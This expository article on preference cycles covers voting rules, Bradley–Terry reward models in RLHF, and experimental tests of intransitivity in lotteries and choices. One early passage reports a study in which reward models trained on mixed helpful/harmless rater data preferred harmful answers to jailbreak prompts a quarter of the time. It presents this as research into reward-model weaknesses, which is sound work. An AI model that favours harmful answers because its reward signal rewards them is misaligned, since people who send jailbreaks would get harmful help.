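Ranking by Borda score also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three groups, B comes first, although it is the last choice of the 25% who rank C, A, B. If they falsely marked A over C, A's total would rise from 1.05 to 1.30, and A, their second choice, would win. They would need to know roughly how the others were voting, which paid raters working separately seldom do.

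Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic to test the effect of one hidden context. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, they had chosen the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They gave each model pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

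| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. It had no input that showed which criterion a rater had applied, so a very helpful answer could earn a high score despite being harmful. This problem can occur without a preference cycle. If a population contains only two rankings, the majority preferences match the more common ranking, so they can't form a cycle.

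The researchers also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpful half, 77% on the harmless half and 53% on both together. Mixing the criteria therefore had a detectable effect. But the answers don't account for all the variation even within one criterion, and the measure doesn't separate disagreement between raters from their mistakes.

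### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judge reward models by two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality means that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

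A model that can give each answer any score meets the first requirement but not the second. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. There is no cycle, and a majority puts A first. But each answer's win rates against the other two add up to 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so Bradley–Terry puts B first. B's total is higher than A's because B wins all of its comparisons with C, while A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C.

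Real reward models can't give every answer an arbitrary score, because they must also score answers that nobody has judged. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, in which each answer has a fixed list of features, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and fitting changes only the weights. They prove that Bradley–Terry fails both requirements with such rewards, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking that some set of weights could produce. The proof also covers many other ways of penalising wrong predictions.

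A version of their example with six answers shows how. Each answer has a value for detail and one for clarity, measured relative to answer 6. For 60% of raters, an answer is worth its detail plus four times its clarity. The other 40% simply dislike detail.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
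| 2 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers answer 5 to answer 6, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is less detailed, but the fitted reward is higher for answer 6. Raters split 60 to 40 on answers 1 and 3, on 3 and 6, and on 1 and 6, and the best way to fit three equal splits is to space the answers evenly. Detail is evenly spaced across these three answers and clarity isn't, so the fit gives detail a weight of 0.22 and clarity a weight of 0.09. The small loss of detail in answer 5 therefore changes the reward more than its small gain in clarity does. The unanimous comparison pushes the weights toward ranking answer 5 higher, but the two answers are so similar that reversing their order would take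 a large change in the weights, which would worsen the fit on other pairs.

Training only on the majority's choice in each pair would restore pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only majority choices can still contradict a unanimous preference. They describe a more complicated method that meets both requirements, and stress that their results are theoretical. The proofs show that failures are possible but not how often they occur.

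*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that the original proof gives a wrong set of weights, which the table above corrects. It also provides some evidence on frequency. The data come from 2,710 votes in an experiment on political deliberation. In each vote, five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In each trial, the researchers drew 500 votes, described every statement by 768 numbers from a standard text-analysis model, and fitted one linear reward to all 2,000 statements.

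The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method that Nasipuri and colleagues designed to follow the majorities reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively. The features could therefore represent almost all of the majority preferences, and most of the reversals in the Bradley–Terry fit came from how it weights the comparisons.

These figures are for the same statements that the researchers used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would do on new ones. A majority among five people may be only three to two, and another five might have voted the other way. Overruling such a majority is much less serious than overruling 65% of a large population.

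### Does one rater per pair solve the problem?

It is surprising that the usual method has produced useful chatbots if it can fail such basic requirements. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how developers collect their data. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt. They prove that the fitted rewards then reproduce the recorded comparisons whenever these form a ranking. If one answer beats all the others in the record, it gets the highest reward.

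The result follows from the win totals. With one judgment per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so an answer's total is the number of others it beats. Among n answers, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, and every other answer has at most n − 2. If there are only three answers and their record is a cycle, each has one win, so they still tie.

However, the guarantee applies to the record, where the majority on each pair is a single rater's choice. Suppose 60% of the population rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and a different random rater judges each pair. A comes first in the record only if two raters both favour A, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B comes first 40% of the time, and the record contains a cycle the remaining 24%. The reward model follows the record in every case, but it is more likely to favour B than A, the answer that most people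 rank first.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose a thousand prompts ask for much the same thing, and the same three kinds of answer come up each time. A network that treats the prompts alike in effect has a thousand judgments of each pair. The win rates are then close to 60%, 60% and 100%, instead of the 0 or 1 that a single judgment gives, and B comes first by Borda score. One judgment per pair protects the majority's choice only if the network scores each prompt separately, but developers train it to generalise across prompts.

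The description of the data also leaves some doubt about how cycles would arise. Many public datasets have only two answers per prompt, which is too few for a cycle. For the more advanced models, Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of its method in 2022, in which each rater received between four and nine answers to rank. This gives between six and 36 comparisons, and they conclude that cycles are possible. But if one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, the comparisons taken from that ranking can't form a cycle. Cycles could appear only if raters judged the pairs separately or if the developer divided the pairs among several people.

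A simpler reason the failures might go unnoticed is that researchers often evaluate a chatbot by its average win rate against other models. The Borda score is also an average win rate, so this kind of evaluation tends to favour what the training already rewards. It wouldn't reveal that a majority preferred a different answer.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of developers' reluctance to pay for more than one judgment per pair. They recommend that developers who do collect several judgments per pair train on the majority verdict alone. This would put A first in the population without a cycle. In the population split 40%, 35% and 25%, each answer beats one other by majority, so all three would get the same reward.

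### Looking for majority cycles in rater data

Direct evidence of majority cycles among raters is hard to find in this literature. Liu and colleagues support their prediction of cycles with a theorem and simulations, and Xiao and colleagues argue from the cost of labelling. Nasipuri and colleagues drop comparisons where necessary to break cycles before fitting, but in their main results they count reversed preferences, not cycles. These papers do not establish how common majority cycles are when people compare AI answers.

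The usual datasets can't settle the question, for several reasons:

- With two answers per prompt, there is no third answer to complete a cycle.
- With one judgment per pair, there are no majorities. A cycle in the record could have any of the three causes.
- If one person ranks all the answers, the format rules out cycles, even for someone who would have produced them in separate comparisons.
- Without rater identities, nobody can check whether the people behind a cycle were each consistent.

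Even a few judgments per pair are weak evidence of whether a population's preferences over one set of answers form a cycle. If five new raters judged each pair in the population of 40%, 35% and 25%, their majorities would form a cycle 48% of the time. If the population were evenly split on every pair, a cycle would still appear 25% of the time. With 101 raters per pair, the true cycle would appear about 98% of the time, but few developers would pay for 303 judgments on three answers.

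Published agreement rates are not enough to identify a cycle, because they don't record which answer won. Suppose 65% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. If 60% prefer C to A, the majorities form a cycle, but if 60% prefer A to C, they give the ranking A, B, C. In both cases, two randomly chosen raters agree 56.3% of the time on average across the three pairs.

High agreement among raters can rule out a majority cycle, but low agreement does not show that one exists. If every rater has a ranking, the triangle inequality limits the three majority shares in a cycle to a total of 2, so their average is at most two thirds. A set of three answers with higher average agreement therefore has no majority cycle. Each set has to be checked separately, because a dataset's average may be well above two thirds due to agreement on factual questions, while cycles remain among answers to questions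 of taste or politics.

The deliberation data are better suited to counting cycles, since each group of five ranked the same four statements. The 2,710 votes contain 10,840 sets of three statements. If everyone had ranked at random, about 750 of these sets, or 6.9%, would form majority cycles. A much lower count would suggest that the participants' rankings share some structure, as those of voters in national elections do. But with only five people per group, any cycles could still be due to who happened to take part.

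## Telling the three causes apart

Suppose a learner knows only that people chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Suppose also that these rates have no sampling error. The learner can then rule out one of the three causes of the cycle, but not the other two.

### What choice rates can settle

The choice rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, so they can't come from a single ranking with random errors, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong on every pair.

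Choice rates alone can't separate disagreement between people from a cyclic rule. If three equal groups hold Condorcet's rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) and nobody makes a mistake, people choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. One person whose rule favours A over B, B over C and C over A, but who misapplies it a third of the time, would produce the same rates. Asking more of the same questions would only measure those three rates more precisely.

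Higher rates can be more informative. A cyclic rule with errors fits any three rates above one half, because we can set each error rate to one minus the observed rate. A mixture of rankings without errors fits only if the three rates add up to at most 2. The rates for Jim's adviser add up to exactly 2.

Adding errors to the mixture doesn't usually help. If a share x of people prefer A to B and everyone has the same error rate e on that pair, the share choosing A is

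x + e(1 − 2x).

When x is above one half, this is less than x, so errors shrink every majority in the cycle and reduce the total. The argument fails if the error rate depends on a person's ranking. Suppose everyone in Condorcet's three groups tosses a coin between their best and worst options and makes no other mistakes. Each rate around the cycle then rises to 5/6. As with Bob's adviser, such errors would be odd, but we can't rule them out from the rates alone.

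All four cases in this table produce choice rates of two thirds around the cycle. To tell them apart, the learner needs to know which answers came from the same person and when each was given.

| Source of the choices | Answer changes if asked again in the same session | Answer changes in a later session | One person's three answers in a session form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups with fixed rankings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
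| One person with a new ranking each session | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| One person with a cyclic rule and an error rate of one third | 44% | 44% | 33% |
| One person with a new ranking for every question | 44% | 44% | 33% |

The last two rows match in every column, and would still match if we added more. In both cases, each answer agrees with the cycle with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Any given record of choices is therefore as likely under one explanation as under the other. To tell these two people apart, we need to know something besides their choices among A, B and C, such as how long they took or what they choose when the options change.

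### Four tests

The next table gives the typical results of four tests when only one cause is present, assuming that errors are independent and that any change in a ranking happens between sessions.

| Cause | One rater repeats a pair | One rater judges all pairs | More raters judge each pair | Attribute gaps change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking with random errors | Some answers change, mostly on close pairs | Occasional cycles, which fade with repetition | Cycles fade if the raters share the ranking | Closer options give more cycles |
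| Attribute-by-attribute rule | Same answer | Same cycle each time | Cycle remains if most raters share the rule | Choices switch at predictable gaps |
| Pooled raters with different rankings | Each rater gives the same answer | No cycles | Majority cycle becomes more certain | Majorities may change, but no rater's choices cycle |
| One person with a changing ranking | Same answer within a session, but perhaps not in the next | No cycles within a session | Doesn't apply, as the variation is within one person | Choices may change, but each session still gives a ranking |

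Adding raters is the weakest of these tests for identifying a cyclic rule, because a cycle that survives in a large sample may mean that the raters share a cyclic rule or that they hold different rankings. Having one rater judge all the pairs distinguishes between the two.

Changing the price gaps can help distinguish a threshold rule from random error. The kettle buyer has a threshold of 20 euros. If the kettles were priced at 120, 115 and 110 euros, no gap would exceed the threshold, so the buyer would always take the better kettle. If they were priced at 150, 125 and 100 euros, every gap would exceed it, so the buyer would always take the cheaper one. The cycle disappears in both cases. If random error were the cause, cycles should become more common as the options get closer in value.

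This test doesn't work for someone who counts attributes, because they ignore the size of the gaps. Their cycle remains until a change reverses which option is better on some attribute. Someone who tests only for thresholds could therefore misidentify a counting rule.

Several causes can act together. A sample may contain people with different rankings and people with comparison rules that produce cycles, and all of them may make mistakes. Researchers then have to estimate how many people of each kind there are.

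### The true-and-error model

The true-and-error model estimates these numbers from repeated answers. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, derives the model from a single pair of options, which each person judges twice within a short session. The model assumes that true preferences don't change during the session, so any change of answer must come from error.

Let p be the share of people who truly prefer A to B, and e the error rate on that pair. Then

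- P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- P(B both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
- P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The last line doesn't contain p. The number of changed answers therefore measures the error rate, whatever people prefer.

Suppose 57 of 100 people choose A twice, 25 choose B twice and 18 change their answer. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives an error rate, e, of 0.1. A received 66% of all the choices. Those choices came from people who prefer A and made no error, and from people who prefer B and made one. If p is the share of people who prefer A, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.66, which gives p = 0.7, slightly more than A's share of the choices.

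The same idea works for cycles. Suppose 1,000 people judge all three pairs twice, and on each pair 18% change their answer, so the error rate is again 0.1. On the first occasion, 211 people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and 112 of them repeat all three choices on the second. Someone who truly has this cyclic preference makes these choices both times if they make no errors, and the probability of that is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Someone with the ranking A, B, C does so only if they mistakenly choose C over A both times and make no other errors, and the probability of that is 0.9⁴ × 0.1², or 0.7%.

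If everyone has one of these two patterns and c is the share with the cyclic preference,

0.531c + 0.0066(1 − c) = 0.112,

so c is about 20%. Could errors alone have produced the 211 cycles? If everyone had the ranking A, B, C, the error rate on A and C would have to be 26%. But then 38% of people would have changed their answer on that pair, instead of 18%, and only 44 would have repeated the cycle, instead of 112.

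With real data, the researcher must allow for all eight possible patterns of preference, six rankings and two cycles. Two sets of three answers can combine in 64 ways, which gives 63 independent counts. The model has ten free parameters, three for the error rates and seven for the shares of the patterns, which leaves 53 degrees of freedom for testing it. The researcher first checks that the model fits, then fits it again without the two cyclic patterns. If the fit becomes much worse, assuming that everyone has a ranking is not enough to explain the answers. These checks can still be made within each session when preferences may change between sessions, although Cha and colleagues had objected that a model allowing such changes would be untestable.

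Measuring errors this way also avoids assuming that they depend on how far apart two options are in value. Birnbaum gives an example of how that assumption can fail. Someone who can't decide between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris will certainly prefer Rome plus a dollar to Rome alone, even though the difference in value is tiny. But adding a dollar to the Rome trip won't settle the choice between Rome and Paris.

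The model assumes that people who prefer A make errors on a pair as often as people who prefer B. Two judgments of each pair can't test this, because changes from A to B are as likely as changes from B to A even if the two error rates differ. That leaves only two independent figures for three unknowns. Birnbaum (2023, *Dominance and transitivity*) therefore asked 220 people to judge each pair four times and fitted a version of the model with two error rates per pair.

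### The dispute over Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries

Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries for which choosing the likelier winner leads to a cycle. They gave eleven sets of three lotteries to 100 students at the University of Warwick. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In their fourth set, these were

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 in every case
- Z: £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. The students chose from every pair of lotteries twice, and between the two rounds they ranked the three lotteries in each set. The researchers paid each student for one randomly drawn choice.

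In the ten sets designed to produce cycles, an average of 26.5% of the students' choice patterns were cyclic, barely more than guessing would produce. But the rates varied widely, and in the fourth set 59% of the students produced a cycle on the first occasion. In the remaining set, modelled on lotteries from older experiments, only 6% of the patterns were cyclic.

Butler and Pogrebna gave two reasons why error was not the main cause. First, students made the same three choices on both occasions in 366 of a possible 1,000 cases, and 117 of these repeated patterns (32%) were cycles. If cycles came only from errors, they should be less common among repeated patterns than among all patterns, because people rarely make the same error twice. They were more common, and the fourth set explains only part of the difference. Without it, cycles still make up 27% of the repeated patterns and 23% of all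 patterns.

The 51 students who changed their answers least often produced an average of 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, and the other 49 averaged 4.6. Random error would normally lead to the opposite result.

Most of the cycles, however, went against the rule that had inspired the lotteries. In the fourth set, students typically chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Across the ten sets, 19% of patterns cycled in this direction and 7% cycled toward the likelier winner. Regret theory can explain the more common direction, because someone who gives extra weight to large differences will be drawn to Z's £27 over a certain £10.

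The pooled choices in the fourth set are weak evidence of true cycles. The students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% and X over Z 73%. These add up to 209%, just over the 200% maximum that a mixture of rankings can produce, but with 100 students the excess could easily be due to chance.

Butler and Pogrebna also used the students' rankings of all three lotteries. Anyone who ranks Y first should choose Y over Z, so if the students drew on the same mixture of rankings in both tasks, the share ranking Y first could not exceed the share choosing Y over Z. In the fourth set, 48.5% ranked Y first, but only 35.5% chose it over Z. This is strong evidence that the mixture differed between the tasks. It is weaker evidence of cycles, because seeing a third lottery may have changed how the students felt about the other two, as Butler and Pogrebna argue.

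Their test of different gaps is more direct. For the eighth set, they swapped the lowest prizes of X and Z and raised Z's top prize to £30. X then paid £15, £15 or £5, and Z paid £30, £3 or £3. Cycles fell from 119 of 200 patterns to 42. The change also brought the average payouts of X and Z closer, from £1.33 apart to 33 pence apart. If the students had valued lotteries by average payout and made more errors on close pairs, this should have made cycles more likely.

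### Birnbaum's reanalysis

Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model to the same choices. In the three sets with convincing evidence of true cycles, the cycles ran in the opposite direction to those that choosing the likelier winner would produce.

| Set | Students who repeated the cycle | Estimated share with the cyclic preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 of 100 | 51% | 40–62% |
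| 7 | 12 of 100 | 34% | 19–52% |
| 10 | 17 of 100 | 38% | 24–59% |

Nobody repeated the likelier-winner cycle in any of these three sets. Across all eleven sets, Birnbaum estimated that 18% of the students had cyclic preferences in the more common direction. A version of the model that allowed only rankings fitted significantly worse in eight of the eleven sets, though the evidence in some of those eight was much weaker than in the three above.

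The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests, since both accept that some of the cycles were real. Butler and Pogrebna emphasised that a cycle was sometimes the most common pattern. Birnbaum called the violations small but systematic, and rejected the idea that people choose the likelier winner. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction.

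The estimate of 51% for the fourth set is still unreliable, because the model fits that set badly. In Birnbaum's table of answers, 37, 41 and 42 of the 100 students changed their choice on the three pairs. If all those changes were independent errors, the error rates would be about 25%, 29% and 30%. At those rates, only about 14 students would have repeated the cycle even if all 100 had the cyclic preference, but 26 did.

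Some students were probably much more consistent than others, or changed their preferences between the two occasions. The number producing this cycle fell from 59 to 39. Birnbaum points out that the ranking task, which forced the students to put the lotteries in order, came in between and may have influenced them. The 26 repeated cycles are still hard to explain by rankings with independent errors. At the error rates just calculated, no ranking would produce the same cycle on both occasions more than about 3% of the time. Sets 7 and 10 provide cleaner evidence, because the model fits both acceptably.

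### The same lotteries in thirty sessions

A study with only two occasions can't show whether a third of people always have a cyclic preference or everyone has one a third of the time. Birnbaum therefore gave four of the sets, including the fourth, to individual students in 30 short sessions within two hours. Each student chose from each pair twice per session, for a total of 60 times. He excluded two students who answered almost at random, which left 22.

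Seven of the 22 people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences, some of them only part of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their preferences had changed during the experiment. For most people, the most common pattern was a ranking.

The dominant cycle from the Warwick experiment almost disappeared. In the set where Birnbaum had estimated that 51% of the earlier students had it, the new estimate was 2%. Over the four sets, its estimated share fell from 33% to 5%, while that of the likelier-winner cycle stayed similar, at 9% compared with 11%. With 22 people, chance differences between samples may explain part of the drop. The display also differed. Birnbaum linked the prizes of both gambles to the colour of a single marble, so participants could compare them colour by colour, whereas Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries were independent of each other.

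One student followed the likelier-winner cycle about 95% of the time. Another followed it in 110 of 120 answers to two of the sets, but gave a ranking in 113 of 120 answers to the other two. A person can therefore have cyclic preferences among some options and a steady ranking of others.

A third student's choices mostly formed rankings at first, but in the last eight sessions they formed the likelier-winner cycle every time in all four sets. This change isn't visible in the totals across sessions. In one set, the student chose X over Y 45% of the time, Y over Z every time, and Z over X 33% of the time. These rates suggest the ranking Y, X, Z, and they satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. The cycle could be found because the session of each choice was recorded. Such records can also explain a cycle away, as recording the day did for Jim's adviser.

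### Fast and slow choices

Response times provide evidence about the cause of a cycle that choices alone can't. People usually take longer and make more errors when choosing between options they value almost equally. A cycle caused by error should therefore include at least one slow choice. If every choice in a cycle was fast, error is a less likely explanation.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani applied this idea to two earlier experiments with gambles. In one, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people chose 48 times from each of 20 pairs. In the other, by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose 20 times from each of ten pairs of gambles similar to Tversky's while in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a pair fast if a person's average decision time on it was below that person's median for all choices.

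| Experiment | Possible cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | Share of these with only fast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues | 20.6% | 54% |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 15.4% | 90% |

Some of the possible cycles involve more than three gambles. The 90% in the second row is striking, but we can't judge how unusual it is without knowing how often all the pairs were fast when there was no violation. An average time can also come from a mixture of quick and slow answers, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues developed a stricter test that uses every response time.

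### Who leads at every deadline

Suppose someone chooses A over B 12 times in 20. The stricter test compares the two options using only the answers given within one second, then within two seconds, and so on for every possible deadline. If A is ahead at one or more deadlines and never behind, the test counts A as truly preferred. If B leads among the fastest answers, the test is inconclusive, even though A leads overall.

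The reasoning starts from a number that we can call the person's leaning towards A. It equals a fixed preference v plus random noise that averages zero. The person chooses A if the leaning is positive and B if it is negative, and answers faster the further it is from zero. All answers before a given deadline therefore have leanings larger than some size k in one direction or the other. If A leads at every deadline, a leaning above k is at least as likely as one below −k, for every k. The average leaning is

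v = ∫₀^∞ [P(leaning > k) − P(leaning < −k)] dk,

and since nothing inside the integral is negative, v can't be negative either. This holds for any shape of noise, as long as it averages zero.

The test can also separate a cyclic rule from a ranking that changes at every question, which no record of choices alone could do. If Jim's adviser values the nearest place at 2, the next at 1 and the farthest at 0, her leaning towards A over B is +1 on Monday, −2 on Wednesday and +1 on Friday. She chooses A slowly on two of the three days and B quickly on the other. B therefore leads at early deadlines, so the test doesn't show that she prefers A.

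Her average leaning is zero. More generally, averaging the values over all days gives each place a single value, and single values can't produce a cycle. So with enough data, a person whose rankings change would never pass the test on all the pairs of a cycle.

The test was conclusive for every pair in 21% of the possible cycles in one experiment and 54% in the other. Of these, 19% and 14%, respectively, were true cycles by the test's standard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that the test confirmed 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in Davis-Stober's experiment and 40% in Kalenscher's. The remaining violations could be errors or true cycles.

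One participant in Kalenscher's experiment shows what a confirmed cycle looks like:

- a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, 65% of the time
- a 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450, 90% of the time
- a 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400, 60% of the time.

This person chose the gamble with the better chance of winning when the two gambles were close and the one with the bigger prize when they were further apart. Tversky's students did the reverse. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that in the most frequent cycles, people accepted small trade-offs of this kind one at a time but rejected them when combined.

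They conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. This conclusion counts only errors that average zero as noise, so if someone misreads a gamble in the same way every time, the test treats the misreading as a preference. The test also assumes that response speed depends only on how strongly a person leans towards one gamble, which would be false for someone who simply recognises one gamble faster than another. Distraction is a smaller worry, because it tends to slow answers down, and the researchers found no significant difference in the share of confirmed cycles between the first and second halves of sessions.

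Limited data are a more serious problem. The proof concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, but each participant in Kalenscher's experiment answered only 20 times per pair. The participant above chose $450 over $400 in 12 of those answers, and someone with no preference would have a 25% chance of choosing it at least that often.

Suppose someone chooses between two options by tossing a coin 20 times, and we count the choices from fastest to slowest. One option or the other is never behind in 35% of such cases, so the test would often detect a preference where none exists. If it did so on all three pairs of a triple, the triple would appear as a cycle a quarter of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use estimated distributions of response times instead of raw counts, so their exact rate may differ. Most participants' choices were also far from random on most pairs. But some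 of the confirmed cycles probably include a pair on which the person had hardly any preference, and repeating the experiment with the same participants would show which cycles return.

Researchers still disagree about how common true cycles are. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) describes violations of transitivity as rare and subject to debate.

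## Three corrections, and the cost of choosing the wrong one

The right correction for a preference cycle depends on its source. If the cycle comes from random error, the learner can collect more answers and fit a ranking. If it comes from a person comparing options attribute by attribute, the learner can infer the person's rule or ask them to settle the conflict. If it comes from pooling people who disagree, the learner can keep their answers separate until somebody decides how to combine them. Each correction does damage when applied to the wrong kind of data.

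### Error: repeat, pool and fit a ranking

A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes when ranking essays needs to repeat comparisons more often for essays that are close in the ranking. Suppose she picks the better essay four times in five when the two are far apart, and two times in three when they are neighbours. The majority of seven judgments is right 97% of the time for the distant pair. The neighbouring pair needs about 25 judgments for the majority to be right 96% of the time.

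Several teachers can share the work if they have the same ranking. Pooling their answers also corrects some mistakes that asking one teacher again can't, such as that teacher's misreading of an essay. *Aggregation* suggests giving more weight to reliable raters and recording how confident they were. The learner should measure reliability by how often raters give the same answer when a question is repeated, because careful raters with unusual tastes disagree with everyone else, as careless raters do.

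The learner then fits one score per essay and treats the remaining cycles as random error. Whether this recovers the teacher's ranking depends on her errors. If she is right more than half the time on every pair, and her errors are independent each time she repeats a comparison, the majority answers will give her ranking once she has judged each pair enough times.

Fitted scores also need strong stochastic transitivity. Under that condition, if A usually beats B, A does at least as well as B against every other option, so A has more wins in total. Bradley–Terry scores rank options by total wins when every pair has equal weight, so they give the right order even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, as it is for a constant error rate. A learner that samples close pairs more often should therefore average the answers for each pair before fitting.

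Without this condition, the scores can be wrong however much data the learner has. Suppose a judge who ranks A above B and B above C makes mistakes in 40% of comparisons involving A, but never when comparing B with C. The majority answer is correct for every pair, but B has 1.4 expected wins to A's 1.2, so the fit puts B first.

Even a large study can leave the order of two close options uncertain. Cattelan analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134, but Barcelona has a slightly higher fitted score because it did better against Milan and Stockholm. The two scores differ by only about a fifth of the standard error.

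Before dismissing the remaining cycles, the learner should check that error can account for them. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, provide a test for comparisons that record a margin, such as a difference in goals. It measures the gaps between the average margins and those the scores predict, relative to the variation between repeated comparisons. If the gaps are too large, a single set of scores is not enough to explain the margins.

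### Splitting the data into scores and cycles

Singh and Davidov also use a method that separates comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 4 points, B to C by 1 and C to A by 1. Least squares chooses the scores that make this sum as small as possible:

(s_A − s_B − 4)² + (s_B − s_C − 1)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

The differences between scores must add up to zero around the loop, but the person's margins add up to 6. With three options, least squares subtracts a third of this total, 2 points, from each margin.

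| Pair | Margin | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The scores are 1 for A, 0 for C and −1 for B. The squared margins add up to 18, with 6 from the score part and 12, or two thirds, from the cyclic part. C scores higher than B, although the person prefers B to C.

This split is called the Hodge decomposition, after a branch of geometry. It works for any number of options, but as options are added, the cyclic part soon takes many more numbers to describe than the scores do. Twenty options have 190 pairs, and the scores use 19 independent numbers while the cyclic part uses the other 171.

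A cyclic part doesn't always mean there is a preference cycle. If a person prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2 and A to C by 1, the loop adds up to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the cyclic part is 1, but the person still ranks the options A, B, C.

The split also can't identify the cause of a cycle, because it uses only the average for each pair, which leaves out who answered and when. To apply it to choice rates, we first turn each rate into the logarithm of its odds. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, every margin is 0.69, the scores are all zero and the cyclic part is 0.69. The result is the same whether the rates come from three friends, from Jim's adviser or from someone who misapplies a cyclic rule a third of the time. Even a judge with a ranking and a constant error rate of 0.2 has a cyclic part of 0.46.

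Singh and Davidov apply their method to the 2022–23 English Premier League season, using the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each team's chances. A ranking alone fitted badly, and their final model has three cycles. In one, Aston Villa beat Brighton, Brighton beat West Ham and West Ham beat Aston Villa. Contrasting styles of play could explain this cycle, but so could changes in form, which the model doesn't include. Each pair of teams met only twice, so chance may also have influenced which cycles the method selected.

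### Attribute rules: learn the rule or ask about trade-offs

The kettle buyer takes the cheaper kettle if the prices differ by more than 20 euros, and otherwise the better one. To represent this, a learner can replace the score of each kettle with a function of two kettles, v(x, y), which is positive if the buyer prefers x to y. It must satisfy

v(x, y) = −v(y, x),

so that swapping the kettles reverses the sign but doesn't change which one wins. A score model is the special case v(x, y) = s(x) − s(y), and the additive difference rule is another special case. A neural network g that reads both options can be made to satisfy the condition by setting v(x, y) = g(x, y) − g(y, x).

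If the function treats every pair separately, it needs 4,950 numbers for 100 kettles and can't predict choices involving a new one. A function that uses prices and quality may need only the threshold. The buyer's first choices show that the threshold is between 15 and 30 euros. If the buyer makes no mistakes, the learner can narrow this range to less than one euro with four questions, each about a price gap in the middle of the remaining range.

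Knowing v is enough to predict the buyer's choice between any two kettles, but not to tell which of the three is best. To find that out, the learner can treat the rule as a shortcut and ask about the trade-off directly. Suppose the buyer says that B's quality is worth 18 euros more than C's, and A's is worth 10 euros more than B's. B is then worth the extra 15 euros it costs over C, but A isn't worth the further 15 euros it costs over B. Subtracting price from value gives the ranking B, C, A. Amounts of money add up, so they can't produce a cycle, but this ranking reverses the buyer's earlier choice of A over B.

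### Should the learner respect the rule?

One argument for overriding a cyclic rule is that other people can exploit it through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the buyer owns kettle C, and a dealer offers to swap it for B if the buyer pays 16 euros. The gap is below the threshold, so the buyer accepts. The dealer then offers to swap B for A for another 16 euros, and the buyer accepts again. Finally, the dealer offers C and 29 euros in return for A. This gap is above the threshold, so the buyer takes the money. The buyer now has the original kettle and 3 euros less.

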